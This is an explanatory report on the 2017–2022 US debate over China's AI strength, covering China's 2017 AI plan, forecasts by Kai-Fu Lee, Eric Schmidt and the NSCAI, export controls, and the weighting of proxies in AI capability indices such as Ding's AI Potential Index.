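# How strong was China in AI? Competing assessments and charges of threat inflation, 2017–2022

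## What was the dispute about China's AI strength?

Between 2017 and 2022, officials, investors and researchers in the United States disagreed about whether China would overtake their country in artificial intelligence (AI), the use of computers for tasks that normally take human judgement, such as recognising faces, translating text and driving cars. The disagreement sharpened in July 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some Americans concluded from the plan that their country had perhaps a decade left in the lead. Others thought, based on China's computer chips and research record, that it was much further behind than the headlines suggested. Members of Congress and federal officials heard from both groups while deciding how much research to fund, which foreign engineers to admit and what technology to stop selling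 to China.

### What goes into an AI system

For decades, programmers built AI by writing out rules for the computer to follow. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Since about 2012, most progress has come from machine learning, in which the computer uses statistics to work out from a large number of examples how an input (such as a photograph) relates to an output (such as a label for what is in it). *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarizes the approach: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

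That sentence includes three of the four inputs that matter here. Data are the examples a system learns from, and algorithms are the procedures it uses to learn. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips. The fourth input is skilled people, who choose the data, devise the algorithms and keep the machines running.

GPT-3, a text-writing system from the American laboratory OpenAI, shows how the inputs fit together, since it could not have been built without every one of them. According to CSET, the engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They devised an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a sentence. Then they ran it on high-performance computers for days as it adjusted those numbers to improve its predictions.

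The inputs to AI differ in how easily they cross borders, and this shaped the dispute. Researchers publish most new algorithms openly, so an idea from California is available in Beijing almost at once. Many Chinese computer scientists had moved to the United States. Chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop. Data are useful mainly for the task they came from. Purchase records, for example, help predict what people will buy next but do not help a self-driving car. Helen Toner of CSET made this point about data at the *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China.

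Much of the disagreement was about which input to AI was decisive. People who thought it was data or the number of engineers had reason to expect a Chinese lead, while those who thought it was advanced chips or the small number of scientists who invent new methods had reason to doubt it.

### The 2017 AI plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) on 20 July 2017. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 at Go, a strategy game that originated in China. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that these defeats played a part in the plan. They called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite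 that alarmed Americans in 1957.

The professors were anonymous, and two people's recollections are weak evidence of why a government acted. Jeffrey Ding's Oxford University study, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), repeats the story but also lists earlier signs of official interest. The Chinese military had begun to put more money into AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014, and AI joined a list of well-funded national "megaprojects" in February 2017. AlphaGo probably sped up an effort that was already under way.

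The plan has three stages, each with a general aim and two targets for the size of the industry. The aims and the figures in renminbi (RMB, China's currency) below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), and the dollar conversions are Ding's.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the advanced countries | RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) |
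| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | RMB 400 billion ($60.3 billion) | RMB 5 trillion ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) | RMB 10 trillion ($1.5 trillion) |

Ding points out that the Chinese term for these figures means gross output, although English-language reports often called them market sizes. Gross output is an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries, so it counts some value twice. A chip, for example, is counted when the chipmaker sells it and again when another firm sells the camera that contains it. The line between "core" and "related" AI is also unclear. Ding's best reading is that core AI covers general-purpose work such as deep learning software and chips, while smart cars, wearable devices and robots count as related. One Chinese market-research firm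 expected the core industry to reach about RMB 15 billion in 2017, so the 2020 target implied a tenfold increase in three years.

None of the figures measures a lead over other countries. China could reach all of them by selling enough face-recognition cameras that run on American chips and methods.

The State Council acknowledged that China was not yet in the lead. It claimed second place in the world for published papers and patents, and world-leading speech and image recognition. In the same section, it conceded that China lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top talent fell far short of demand. Much of what American sceptics later wrote about China's weaknesses was already in this document, which other Americans cited as proof of China's strength.

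The Chinese government mostly left it to others to achieve the goals of its AI plan. In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Matt Sheehan compared the plan with China's high-speed rail network, which central officials designed and state-owned firms built. He argued that AI could not work like that because private companies held most of the expertise and the technology had too many uses for a ministry to direct. In English translation, the plan has about 530 words of strategic goals and more than 6,700 words of tasks, including maritime robots, smart parcel sorting and smart fisheries. Sheehan called the list of tasks a "wish list". Local officials seeking promotion would pick something from it that they could deliver, then use subsidies and government contracts to get companies to build it.

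His examples ranged from a branch of the Beijing police, which spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software to track people through security cameras, to a development zone in Nanjing, which put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund. Ding told the Commission that within a year of the plan, 15 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had issued their own AI plans, and their combined targets for the size of the industry were nearly three times the national target for 2020. The provinces were competing for Beijing's attention, more or less as the central government wanted, rather than making sober forecasts.

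The plan was still more than a statement of ambitions. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, compared it to a letter to Santa Claus, but added that officials had put real political capital into drafting it and would commit considerable resources to carrying it out. Sheehan expected waste and corruption on the order of tens of billions of dollars, but still thought the approach could meet the economic targets because local subsidies help companies turn proven technology into products. He was less sure about scientific breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to buy. The local projects that MacroPolo later mapped fit that expectation, as they leaned heavily towards applications and included little fundamental research.

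### Two readings of China's position

Advocates of the overtaking case argued that China would match the United States in AI and then pass it within about a decade. The best known had worked in the technology business, including Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Senior military officers, former defence officials and some members of government advisory bodies made similar arguments. Advocates pointed to China's enormous online population and the data it produced, the growing number of Chinese engineers, and a government that had put AI near the top of its priorities. Many of them thought the United States had no comparable strategy and was wasting its head start.

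The sceptical assessments came mostly from academics and think-tank analysts, several of whom read Chinese and worked from Chinese documents. They found China's capability smaller or narrower than commonly claimed. In early 2018 Ding put it at about half of America's, on a rough index that he presented as a first cut. A year later he told the Commission that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." He blamed much of the confusion on the word AI, which people used for anything from branches of mathematics to swarms of drones, so they mistook a Chinese success in one area for strength across the field. The sceptics gave most weight to advanced chips and to foundational research, meaning work that produces new general methods. Some critics also accused the other side of threat inflation, meaning presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports.

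Many people did not fit neatly into either group. Elsa Kania, another of the plan's translators, described China's shortcomings at some length but still thought the country might lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process."

### Four questions in one

Kania's position sounds contradictory only to someone who treats the dispute as a single question. It contained at least four:

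1. How capable was China at the time?
2. How fast was it gaining?
3. What did its government intend to do with AI?
4. What should the United States do about it?

Commentators often treated China's stated goals as evidence of hostility or of current strength. When the plan came out, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) presented a development target as a declaration of war in its headline. Schmidt, by MacroPolo's account, cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States. A goal for 2030 is evidence of what a government wants, but it is weak evidence of how good the country's laboratories were in 2017, and the Chinese government had said in the same document that they were behind.

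China's level in AI and its speed of progress are just as easy to confuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* has an alarming title but describes China as still behind the United States and its allies overall. The two are consistent, because a country that is behind can be catching up fast. A measurement of China's position in a single year, however careful, therefore could not refute a claim about where it would be in ten years. That would require a trend and some reason to think it will continue.

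Creemers warned against reading the plan as a bid for world domination. He wrote that Chinese officials were mainly thinking about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country and traffic in its big cities. That seems to describe most of the text accurately, but the drafters also wrote about using AI to strengthen national defence and sharing advances between civilian and military institutions. American defence planners could hardly ignore those passages. China's intentions also changed over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy since 2017 has swung between promoting AI and controlling it, depending partly on how far ahead or behind the leadership believed the country to be.

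The answer to the last question does not follow from the answers to the other three. Someone could think China was well behind and want to restrict its access to American technology to keep it there. Ding, who also thought China was behind, told the Commission that leaving policy roughly unchanged would be defensible. Toner said at the same hearing that broad restrictions on AI research would slow American laboratories and push foreign scientists to work elsewhere, which would hurt the United States however strong China was.

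### What an export control is

Much of the policy argument ended up being about export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. About 95 per cent of the items exported from the United States need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*.

The Commerce Department matters most for AI because its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications, including computer chips. The State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains that the bureau keeps a list of controlled items and that exporters must apply for a licence to ship them to restricted destinations.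 The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications and object. Commerce can also require a licence because of who the buyer is or how they plan to use the item, even if it is not on the list. Its Entity List names foreign organisations, including the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, that exporters may supply only with a licence.

Export controls cover know-how as well as hardware. If an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen working in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. In 2019 about 44 per cent of the deemed-export licences that the bureau reviewed were for Chinese nationals. Congress widened the system in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act, which required the executive branch to identify emerging technologies that might need new controls. The Congressional Research Service's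 *Export Controls* (2021) lists AI among the candidates.

An export control works only if the buyer cannot get the same thing somewhere else. Since 1969 Congress has required officials to consider whether foreign suppliers offer a comparable product, because if they do, a ban costs American firms sales without denying the other country anything. Openly published algorithms are available to anyone, so controlling them would not work. Advanced chips looked far more promising to control because only a few companies could make them, and in October 2022 the United States moved to cut off China's access to high-end chips.

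## Who said China would overtake the United States, and why?

The best-known argument that China would overtake the United States came from Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018. Few people knew both countries' technology industries as well as Lee did. He was born in Taiwan and went to school in Tennessee. He became known for his doctoral thesis on speech recognition, then set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and ran Google's Chinese business. According to a January 2025 profile in The Wire China, American senators read advance copies of the book, and it reached number six on the *New York Times* bestseller list.

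### From discovery to implementation

Lee thought that scientists had already made the breakthrough that mattered most. This was deep learning, the form of machine learning behind most of the recent progress. Consultant's Mind (2020) quotes him as writing that much of the "difficult, but abstract work of AI research has been done", which left entrepreneurs to turn algorithms into businesses. The same had happened with electricity, where most of the money went to the people who wired buildings and sold appliances, long after the original discoveries. His argument runs roughly as follows:

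1. Engineers everywhere know the main algorithms, so inventing one no longer gives a country a lasting edge.
2. Companies therefore compete on how quickly and how well they turn algorithms into products. For this they need data, money, long hours and a large number of competent engineers.
3. China has more of these than the United States, and a government that is keen to help.
4. China will therefore catch up with the United States and probably pass it.

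Lee made most of these points in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about the book. He said that "speed, execution, capital, and access to a large amount of data" were what mattered now, and that China had the edge in each. In its review, Fortune (2018) summarized his view that engineers "need only be competent, not geniuses". In a May 2020 interview with Project Syndicate, Lee also listed "strong and pragmatic government policy" among China's advantages.

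Lee gave an example of each advantage. He said Chinese founders copied rivals, worked punishing hours and kept adding features until a product worked, which is how Tencent built WeChat, an app for messaging, payments, taxis and much else. Google probably had more users than Tencent, he accepted, but he thought Tencent knew far more about each of its own because the average Chinese internet user spent half their time online inside WeChat. Whether such data helped as much as he expected is a separate question. His example of government support was self-driving lorries. China was building roads to suit them, while the American truckers' union was asking President Trump to keep them off the highways. If the United States held back, Lee expected Chinese companies to run the lorries, collect the data, improve the software and eventually export it.

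Lee accepted that the United States was ahead in research. In Frank Diana's (2018) summary of the book, America had "dominated in the age of expertise". Lee's argument therefore depended on research no longer deciding who led. If it still did, he had already conceded the other side's main point.

Lee also had a financial interest in the answer. His fund, Sinovation Ventures, manages about $3 billion and has backed more than 400 companies, including the face-recognition firm Megvii and the self-driving firm WeRide. Most of its investments are in China, and The Wire China found Chinese government bodies among its investors, including Xiamen's city finance bureau, which put in roughly $68 million. In *AI Everywhere*, Lee announced the age of implementation and in the next sentence cited "our invested portfolios, primarily in China" as evidence. These holdings gave him a reason to want other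 people to believe his argument, but they do not discredit it, since an investor who believed it would naturally buy Chinese companies.

Lee thought the race between the United States and China was the less important of his book's two subjects. In the second half, he told readers not to waste time worrying about who would win, because automation would destroy jobs in both countries.

### When would China catch up?

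The most widely repeated forecast is attributed to Eric Schmidt, although he was summarizing the Chinese government's strategy. In November 2017, when he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, he spoke at an AI summit held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Defense One* reported the talk under the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). In the transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt told the audience that he had read China's new AI strategy and that it was "pretty simple": China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He then pointed out that the Chinese government had said this.

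This was a loose summary of the 2017 AI plan, under which China aimed to lead in only some technologies and applications by 2025. At the same event, a State Department official misquoted Schmidt as having said that China would be *ahead* by 2020, and Schmidt did not correct him.

Asked about the next five years, Schmidt gave his own forecast. He assumed that the American lead would continue while China caught up "extremely quickly", so that the two countries would "possibly" be level by about the end of 2022. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. His reasons concerned talent and American policy much more than data. He said that Chinese programmers kept winning international coding contests, and that China's top computer scientists had all come to watch AlphaGo play in Wuzhen. The US government, in his view, had no strategy, was proposing to cut research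 budgets and was turning away brilliant Iranian computer scientists whom he wanted to hire.

In August 2020, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which Eric Schmidt wrote with Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard. They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security applications of AI. They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. The expected date of parity had moved back from about 2022 to about 2025, although the language had become more alarmed.

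Allison and Schmidt offered much more evidence than Schmidt had in 2017. They compared the two countries' products, financial markets, papers and patents, contest results, talent, and political settings. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 face-recognition competition. China produced 185,000 computer science graduates a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, projected that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 1 per cent of AI papers by 2025.

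The evidence varies in quality. The payment figures, for example, mostly reflect Americans' preference for credit cards. The face-recognition results are much better evidence because they compare how well systems perform the same task.

The two authors also accepted Lee's premise only conditionally. They wrote that China had the advantage if the coming decade was one of implementation, but that breakthroughs like the invention of deep learning, if they produced the biggest advances, would favor the United States, which employed half of the world's AI "superstars" and could recruit from every country.

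In *The Great Tech Rivalry* (December 2021), Allison, Klyman and two co-authors repeated that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor" but dropped the words that had limited the claim to applications. They attributed the phrase to Schmidt and cited the paper Allison had written with him.

Some of the updated numbers were less favorable to China. In 2020 Allison and Schmidt had counted nine Chinese firms among the world's 20 most valuable internet companies, and the new count was seven. They had described the top ten AI start-ups as half Chinese and half American, while the new list of the ten most valuable had three Chinese companies and seven American ones. The lists may not be strictly comparable, but neither comparison suggests that China was pulling ahead. The newer report also says that Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, but its source is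 a February 2018 article about funding in 2017. The figure was therefore four years old when the report came out.

### The commission's more careful version

The forecast with the most official weight came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body of 15 technologists, executives and former officials that Congress set up in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Schmidt chaired it. In NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021), the commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". They used this forecast to argue for much higher federal spending. Schmidt and Work made a milder claim about the present in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where they described China as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications".

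Robert Work, the vice-chair and a former deputy secretary of defence, said more bluntly at a Pentagon press conference that April, "We do not believe China is ahead right now in AI." The commissioners had divided AI into six layers and judged who led in each. The table is based on Breaking Defense's *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas* (2021).

| Layer | Who led | Work's explanation |
|---|---|---|
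| Talent | United States | It attracted the best people from around the world, but could lose them through bad immigration policy |
| Hardware | United States and its allies | China would gain the advantage if it took over Taiwan and its chip factories |
| Algorithms | United States | China could catch up in five to ten years |
| Data | China | It had a lot of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
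| Applications | China | It was a little ahead in putting them to use at scale |
| Integration | China | It had a coherent strategy for fitting the layers together |

Although each country led in three areas, Work put the United States ahead overall because he considered talent, hardware and algorithms "so central and important". Lee's weighting was nearly the opposite. In NSCAI's *AI in Context*, the commissioners called talent "the most essential requirement", whereas Lee thought that competent engineers with enough data would do. So people who agreed that China might overtake the United States disagreed on why. Lee expected it because he thought brilliant researchers mattered less than before, while the commissioners feared that the United States would fail to train or admit enough of them.

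These forecasts were also less independent than they looked, since the warning that appeared in several places in 2021 came largely from the same few people. Schmidt chaired the commission, co-wrote the 2020 paper and reviewed a draft of *The Great Tech Rivalry*, which listed him, Lee and the NSCAI among its main sources on AI.

### The claim that China had already won

Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned in September 2021 as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, went further than any of them the following month. He told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the contest was "already a done deal", according to Reuters' *China has won AI battle with US, Pentagon's ex-software chief says* (2021).

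He softened his claim almost at once. "We have not lost the war but we need to wake up," he told The Washington Times (2021) on 11 October. In a LinkedIn post that Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) reproduced, he insisted he had never said the United States had lost, only that it would have no chance of winning in 15 years if it did not change. But in the same post he wrote that China was leading in AI and cyber "NOW".

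Chaillan made three kinds of claim, and the evidence for them varied widely. He supported his claim that China already led with almost nothing an outsider could check. He told The Washington Times that technology workers who disliked the military "don't see the classified stuff we see". He may well have seen worrying intelligence, but outsiders could not assess it.

He gave general reasons for his claim that China would pull away. He said that China had a much larger population, and that its companies had to work with the government and were investing heavily without regard to ethics. Google, by contrast, was reluctant to work with the Pentagon, and Americans held long debates about the ethics of AI. These are reasons to expect China's military to adopt AI faster, but he did not estimate how much faster.

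Chaillan's most detailed complaints were about Pentagon bureaucracy. The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* quotes his resignation letter, in which he objected to putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no relevant experience in charge of computer systems for up to four million users. He said he had spent his time "fixing basic cloud things and laptops". By his account, SpaceX could update its software in a day, while the government took between one and five years. He knew this first-hand, and there is little reason to doubt the general picture. But it is evidence about how the Pentagon bought and ran software, and a country with the best AI laboratories in the world could still have a defence ministry that does this badly.

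The replies were not much better supported. Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, called the claim "absolutely not true" in Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021). He said "we have the best AI technology", counting the military, the intelligence agencies, the rest of the government and industry together, but granted that China was very good at using AI to control people. He and Chaillan were partly addressing different questions, since Iyer was defending the technology Americans had and Chaillan was mostly attacking the Pentagon's failure to use it. Chaillan responded by calling for Iyer to resign.

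In a rebuttal published by The Next Web (2021), the writer claimed that the United States led in every area of AI, partly because the Pentagon's research agency had invented the internet and GPS. Inventions that old are weak evidence about AI in 2021. Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist, made the better point to The Washington Times (2021) that private companies did much of the innovating in the United States, so the Pentagon's slowness did not mean the whole country was slow. "We haven't lost yet," he wrote, "but we could if we don't invest in the future."

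Two months later, Allison and colleagues cited Chaillan's "done deal" remark as a sign of China's progress without mentioning that he had taken it back.

### Was the age of discovery over?

Lee's central premise was about the technology more than about China, and developments within two years cast doubt on it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code without separate training for each task. Google researchers had introduced its underlying design, the transformer, in 2017, only a year before Lee's book appeared. Researchers were still finding new general methods that changed what AI could do.

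Large general-purpose models also changed which inputs were scarce. Lee had pictured companies gathering data for one application at a time, such as payment records to predict who would repay a loan. Developers could now train a single model on text taken largely from the open web and adapt it to many jobs. WeChat's purchase records were of little use for that, but computing power, which was not on Lee's list of what mattered, became far more important.

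Schmidt and Allison had also underrated the importance of computing power. When a moderator asked in 2017 whether the United States should withhold parts of AI technology from other countries, Schmidt doubted that this would work, because AI had no equivalent of the fissile material in a nuclear bomb. In their Belfer Center paper, he and Allison wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power". They did expect the United States to lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade, a concession that turned out to be much more important than it seemed at the time.

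The commission's leaders, Schmidt and Work, had noticed the change by 2021. They wrote that the need for computing power and data was "soaring at the cutting edge", and worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. In 2020 Allison and Schmidt had written that the United States would have the advantage if progress came from breakthroughs like deep learning, but in December 2021 Allison and his colleagues wrote of breakthroughs "in algorithms and hardware". By that test, the models that followed were to the United States' advantage.

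Lee could reply that building GPT-3 was much like implementation, since it took a known design, a great deal of money and very good engineering. This is partly right, and it suggests that his line between discovery and implementation was never very sharp. But it does not support his conclusion, because the work still depended on a small number of exceptional researchers and huge quantities of advanced chips, and the United States had the advantage in both.

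After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Lee founded 01.AI in Beijing to build large language models, the same type of system as GPT-3. He said Chinese businesses would otherwise "fall way behind". In The Wire China's profile, the New York University business professor Arun Sundararajan called the prediction that China would lead the world in AI "premature".

That verdict dates from January 2025, and the gap has since looked much smaller. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that China might be only months away from its own, cheaper versions of Mythos, one of the strongest American models. The failure of Lee's premise removed his main reason for expecting China to pull ahead, but China could still catch up for other reasons. Published methods spread quickly, as Lee said, and a large supply of well-trained engineers helps with both discovery and implementation.

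Several other parts of the overtaking case did not depend on the premise that little was left to discover. Chinese firms were selling face recognition on a huge scale, and the police could use it regardless of who invented the next algorithm. The complaints about the Pentagon's slowness also held, because a breakthrough does little for a military that takes years to install it. Schmidt's 2017 advice to fund basic research and let in more foreign scientists was stronger without the premise, since it made sense only if there was still a lot left to discover.

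It also remained unclear which country would make the most use of AI, and that would not necessarily be the country with the best model. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were working on everything from chips to applications, but that their goal was to put AI to use, not to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can.

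## How can a country's AI strength be measured?

Analysts can't measure a country's strength in AI directly, so they use proxies, which are countable things such as research papers or chip sales that they expect to rise and fall with that strength. To combine proxies into a single score, they have to decide which to include, how to put them on one scale and how much weight to give each. Kai-Fu Lee and the NSCAI's commissioners disagreed about the weights.

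### Ding's AI Potential Index

Jeffrey Ding published his AI Potential Index in March 2018, eight months after China's 2017 AI plan. He divided AI capability into four "drivers" and measured each with one to three proxies. For each proxy, he calculated every country's share of the world total. He averaged the shares within each driver and then averaged the four drivers, so a country that controlled all of the world's AI would score 100.

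| Driver | Proxies, with China's share of the world total and then America's | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 (4%, 50%); funding for makers of one type of chip, 2017 (7.6%, 42.4%) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (20%, 5.5%) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts (13.1%, 26.2%); presentations at a leading AI conference, 2015 (20.5%, 48.4%) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
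| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017 (23%, 42%); investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 (6.6%, 43.4%); funding for AI start-ups, 2017 (48%, 38%) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Average of the four drivers** | | **17** | **33** |

Axios soon reported the result under the headline *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*, which left out Ding's qualifications and reads like a judgement on how well Chinese systems worked. Ding had estimated that China had about half as large a share as the United States of the things on his list. He also warned that the proxies were imperfect and that he could not count some important things, such as exceptional researchers or the quality of data.

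### How much does the weighting matter?

Ding gave the four drivers equal weight, mainly because nobody knew the right weights. He cited a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely about which inputs mattered most for progress. Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought data mattered most and that China's lead in it would outweigh its deficits in other areas.

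Ding tested this by asking how much more data would have to count for the two countries to be level. He multiplied the data driver by a number, x, and divided each of the other three by x. China's other three drivers add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the scores are equal when

20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

Collecting the terms gives 14.5x = 76.1/x, so x² is about 5.2 and x is about 2.29. Because the weight on data is multiplied by x and the other weights are divided by x, data counts x² times as much as each other driver, or about 5.2 times. Ding wrote "over four times", which is true but understates his result. Data would have to make up about 64 per cent of the index instead of 25 per cent.

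One input seems unlikely to matter that much, so Lu's argument looks weak on these figures. Someone who thought chips were decisive might instead count hardware double. China's score would then be (2 × 5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) ÷ 5, or about 15, and the American score would rise to about 35. This weighting was probably more accurate than equal weights, given how much computing power the leading models came to need.

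### How much do the proxies matter?

A weakness of the test is that it measures the data driver by a single indicator, the number of mobile users. Ding chose it because he had found forecasts of China's share of the world's data but nothing comparable for the United States. His American figure, 416.7 million, is far larger than the country's population because the World Bank series behind it counts subscriptions rather than individual users. His percentages for the two countries also imply slightly different world totals, although correcting this would barely change the scores.

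The bigger problem is that the proxy counts people by where they live. American technology companies collected data all over the world, while Chinese ones did most of their business at home. Counting the customers of each country's companies instead would have reduced or erased China's lead in data.

Other proxies would have made China's lead in data much larger. Ding mentions a joint report in which Lee's investment fund and the consultancy Eurasia Group argued that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans. If, for illustration, this gave China 50 per cent of the world's useful data and the United States 1 per cent, data would need to count only about one and a half times as much as each other driver for the countries to tie. The required weight of 5.2 therefore depends on a proxy that Ding chose because it was available.

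The commercial driver has the opposite problem, because its three proxies give conflicting results. Chinese companies received 6.6 per cent of the world's AI investment between 2012 and 2016, but Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of AI start-up funding in 2017. If Ding had used only the first figure, the overall scores would have been about 12 for China and 33 for the United States. With only the second, they would have been about 23 and 32. China's capability therefore ranges from 37 to 71 per cent of America's, depending on which proxy is used for one of the four drivers. Some of that range reflects real and rapid change in China, which an average over several years hides.

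Averaging in two stages also produces some odd weights. Mobile subscriptions count for a quarter of the index, as much as all three commercial proxies together. An eighth of the index depends on funding for companies that make field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. But Ding wrote that graphics processing units were the best option for training AI, and that China was particularly dependent on foreign suppliers for them. A proxy based on those chips would probably have lowered China's score.

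The United States still leads after any one of these changes, as long as the drivers have equal weight. But if the made-up payment shares replace mobile users *and* the 2017 funding figures represent the whole commercial sector, China scores about 30 and the United States about 31. Ding's finding that the United States was ahead is therefore fairly secure, but his estimate that China was half as strong is not.

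### The Center for Data Innovation's rankings

In August 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, published a larger scoring exercise, *Who Is Winning the AI Race*. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019) compared China, the United States and the European Union on 30 metrics. They gave each metric two to five points and divided the points among the three in proportion to their figures. For example, China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States 116 and the EU 92, so of the two points for that metric, China got 1.0, the United States 0.5 and the EU 0.4. Where they had no usable numbers, they ranked the three and split the points 3:2:1, regardless of how large the gaps were.

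The next table gives their scores for China and then for the United States, along with the scores from the January 2021 update, *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021). "Development" covers AI companies, their funding and their patents. The EU received the remaining points.

| Category | Points available | 2019 | 2021 | 2019, adjusted for workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 2.1, 6.7 | 2.1, 6.7 | 0.9, 8.4 |
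| Research | 15 | 3.6, 7.6 | 4.1, 7.2 | 1.8, 9.3 |
| Development | 25 | 4.8, 14.9 | 4.1, 15.5 | 1.4, 19.0 |
| Adoption | 10 | 7.7, 1.0 | 7.7, 1.0 | 4.7, 2.9 |
| Data | 25 | 11.6, 8.1 | 11.6, 8.0 | 7.9, 11.0 |
| Hardware | 10 | 2.5, 6.0 | 2.3, 6.3 | 0.8, 7.6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **32.3, 44.2** | **32.0, 44.6** | **17.5, 58.2** |

China scored almost three-quarters as much as the United States on this index, compared with about half on Ding's. Much of the difference comes from the weights. Hardware made up a quarter of Ding's index but a tenth of this one, and Ding's had no category for adoption, where China did best. If hardware and data swapped weights, the 2019 totals would be about 29 for China and 48 for the United States. If all six categories counted equally, they would be about 34 and 43. The United States leads each time, but its lead ranges from 9 to 19 points.

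The period a metric covers also affects the result. One metric counts highly cited patents since 1960, and the United States had 28,031 compared with China's 691. A country that entered the industry late could file excellent patents for years and still do badly on that measure.

Adjusting for the size of the workforce changes the results more than any reasonable change of weights. China had nearly five times as many workers as the United States, so its total falls to 17.5, behind the EU's 24.3, while the American total rises to 58.2. Figures per worker are more useful for judging how far AI is changing ordinary work. Totals are usually more relevant to the rivalry that worried policymakers in Washington, because a country needs to invent an algorithm only once, however many people it employs. Some of the adjusted metrics also make little sense. A country with one million workers and one firm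 designing AI chips would score three times as high as the United States for such firms per worker.

Totals can also mislead. In the surveys that Castro and colleagues used, 32 per cent of Chinese firms were adopting AI in 2018, compared with 22 per cent of American firms. For the unadjusted ranking, they converted these percentages into numbers of workers, 252 million in China and 36 million in the United States. This turned a modest Chinese lead into a sevenfold one, mostly because China has more people.

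The 2021 update shows how hard it is to read a trend from such scores. Castro and McLaughlin found that China had gained on the United States, or extended its lead, in more than half of the metrics with new data. Yet China's total fell by 0.3 points and America's rose by 0.4. The main reason was investment, one of the most heavily weighted metrics. In 2017 and 2018 Chinese AI firms raised 80 per cent as much as American ones, but in 2019 only about 40 per cent. A quarter of the points could not change, because the update had no new figures for talent or adoption. The scoring of research had also changed slightly in China's favour, with less weight on citations of a country's papers and some on downloads. These changes of less than half a point in the totals mean very little, because a different set of weights can shift the gap by ten points.

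### Ahead in which part of AI?

The word AI is used loosely, a more basic problem that better weights would not solve. Ding called this the "AI abstraction problem" in his June 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A total score makes the problem worse because it combines unlike things under a single name.

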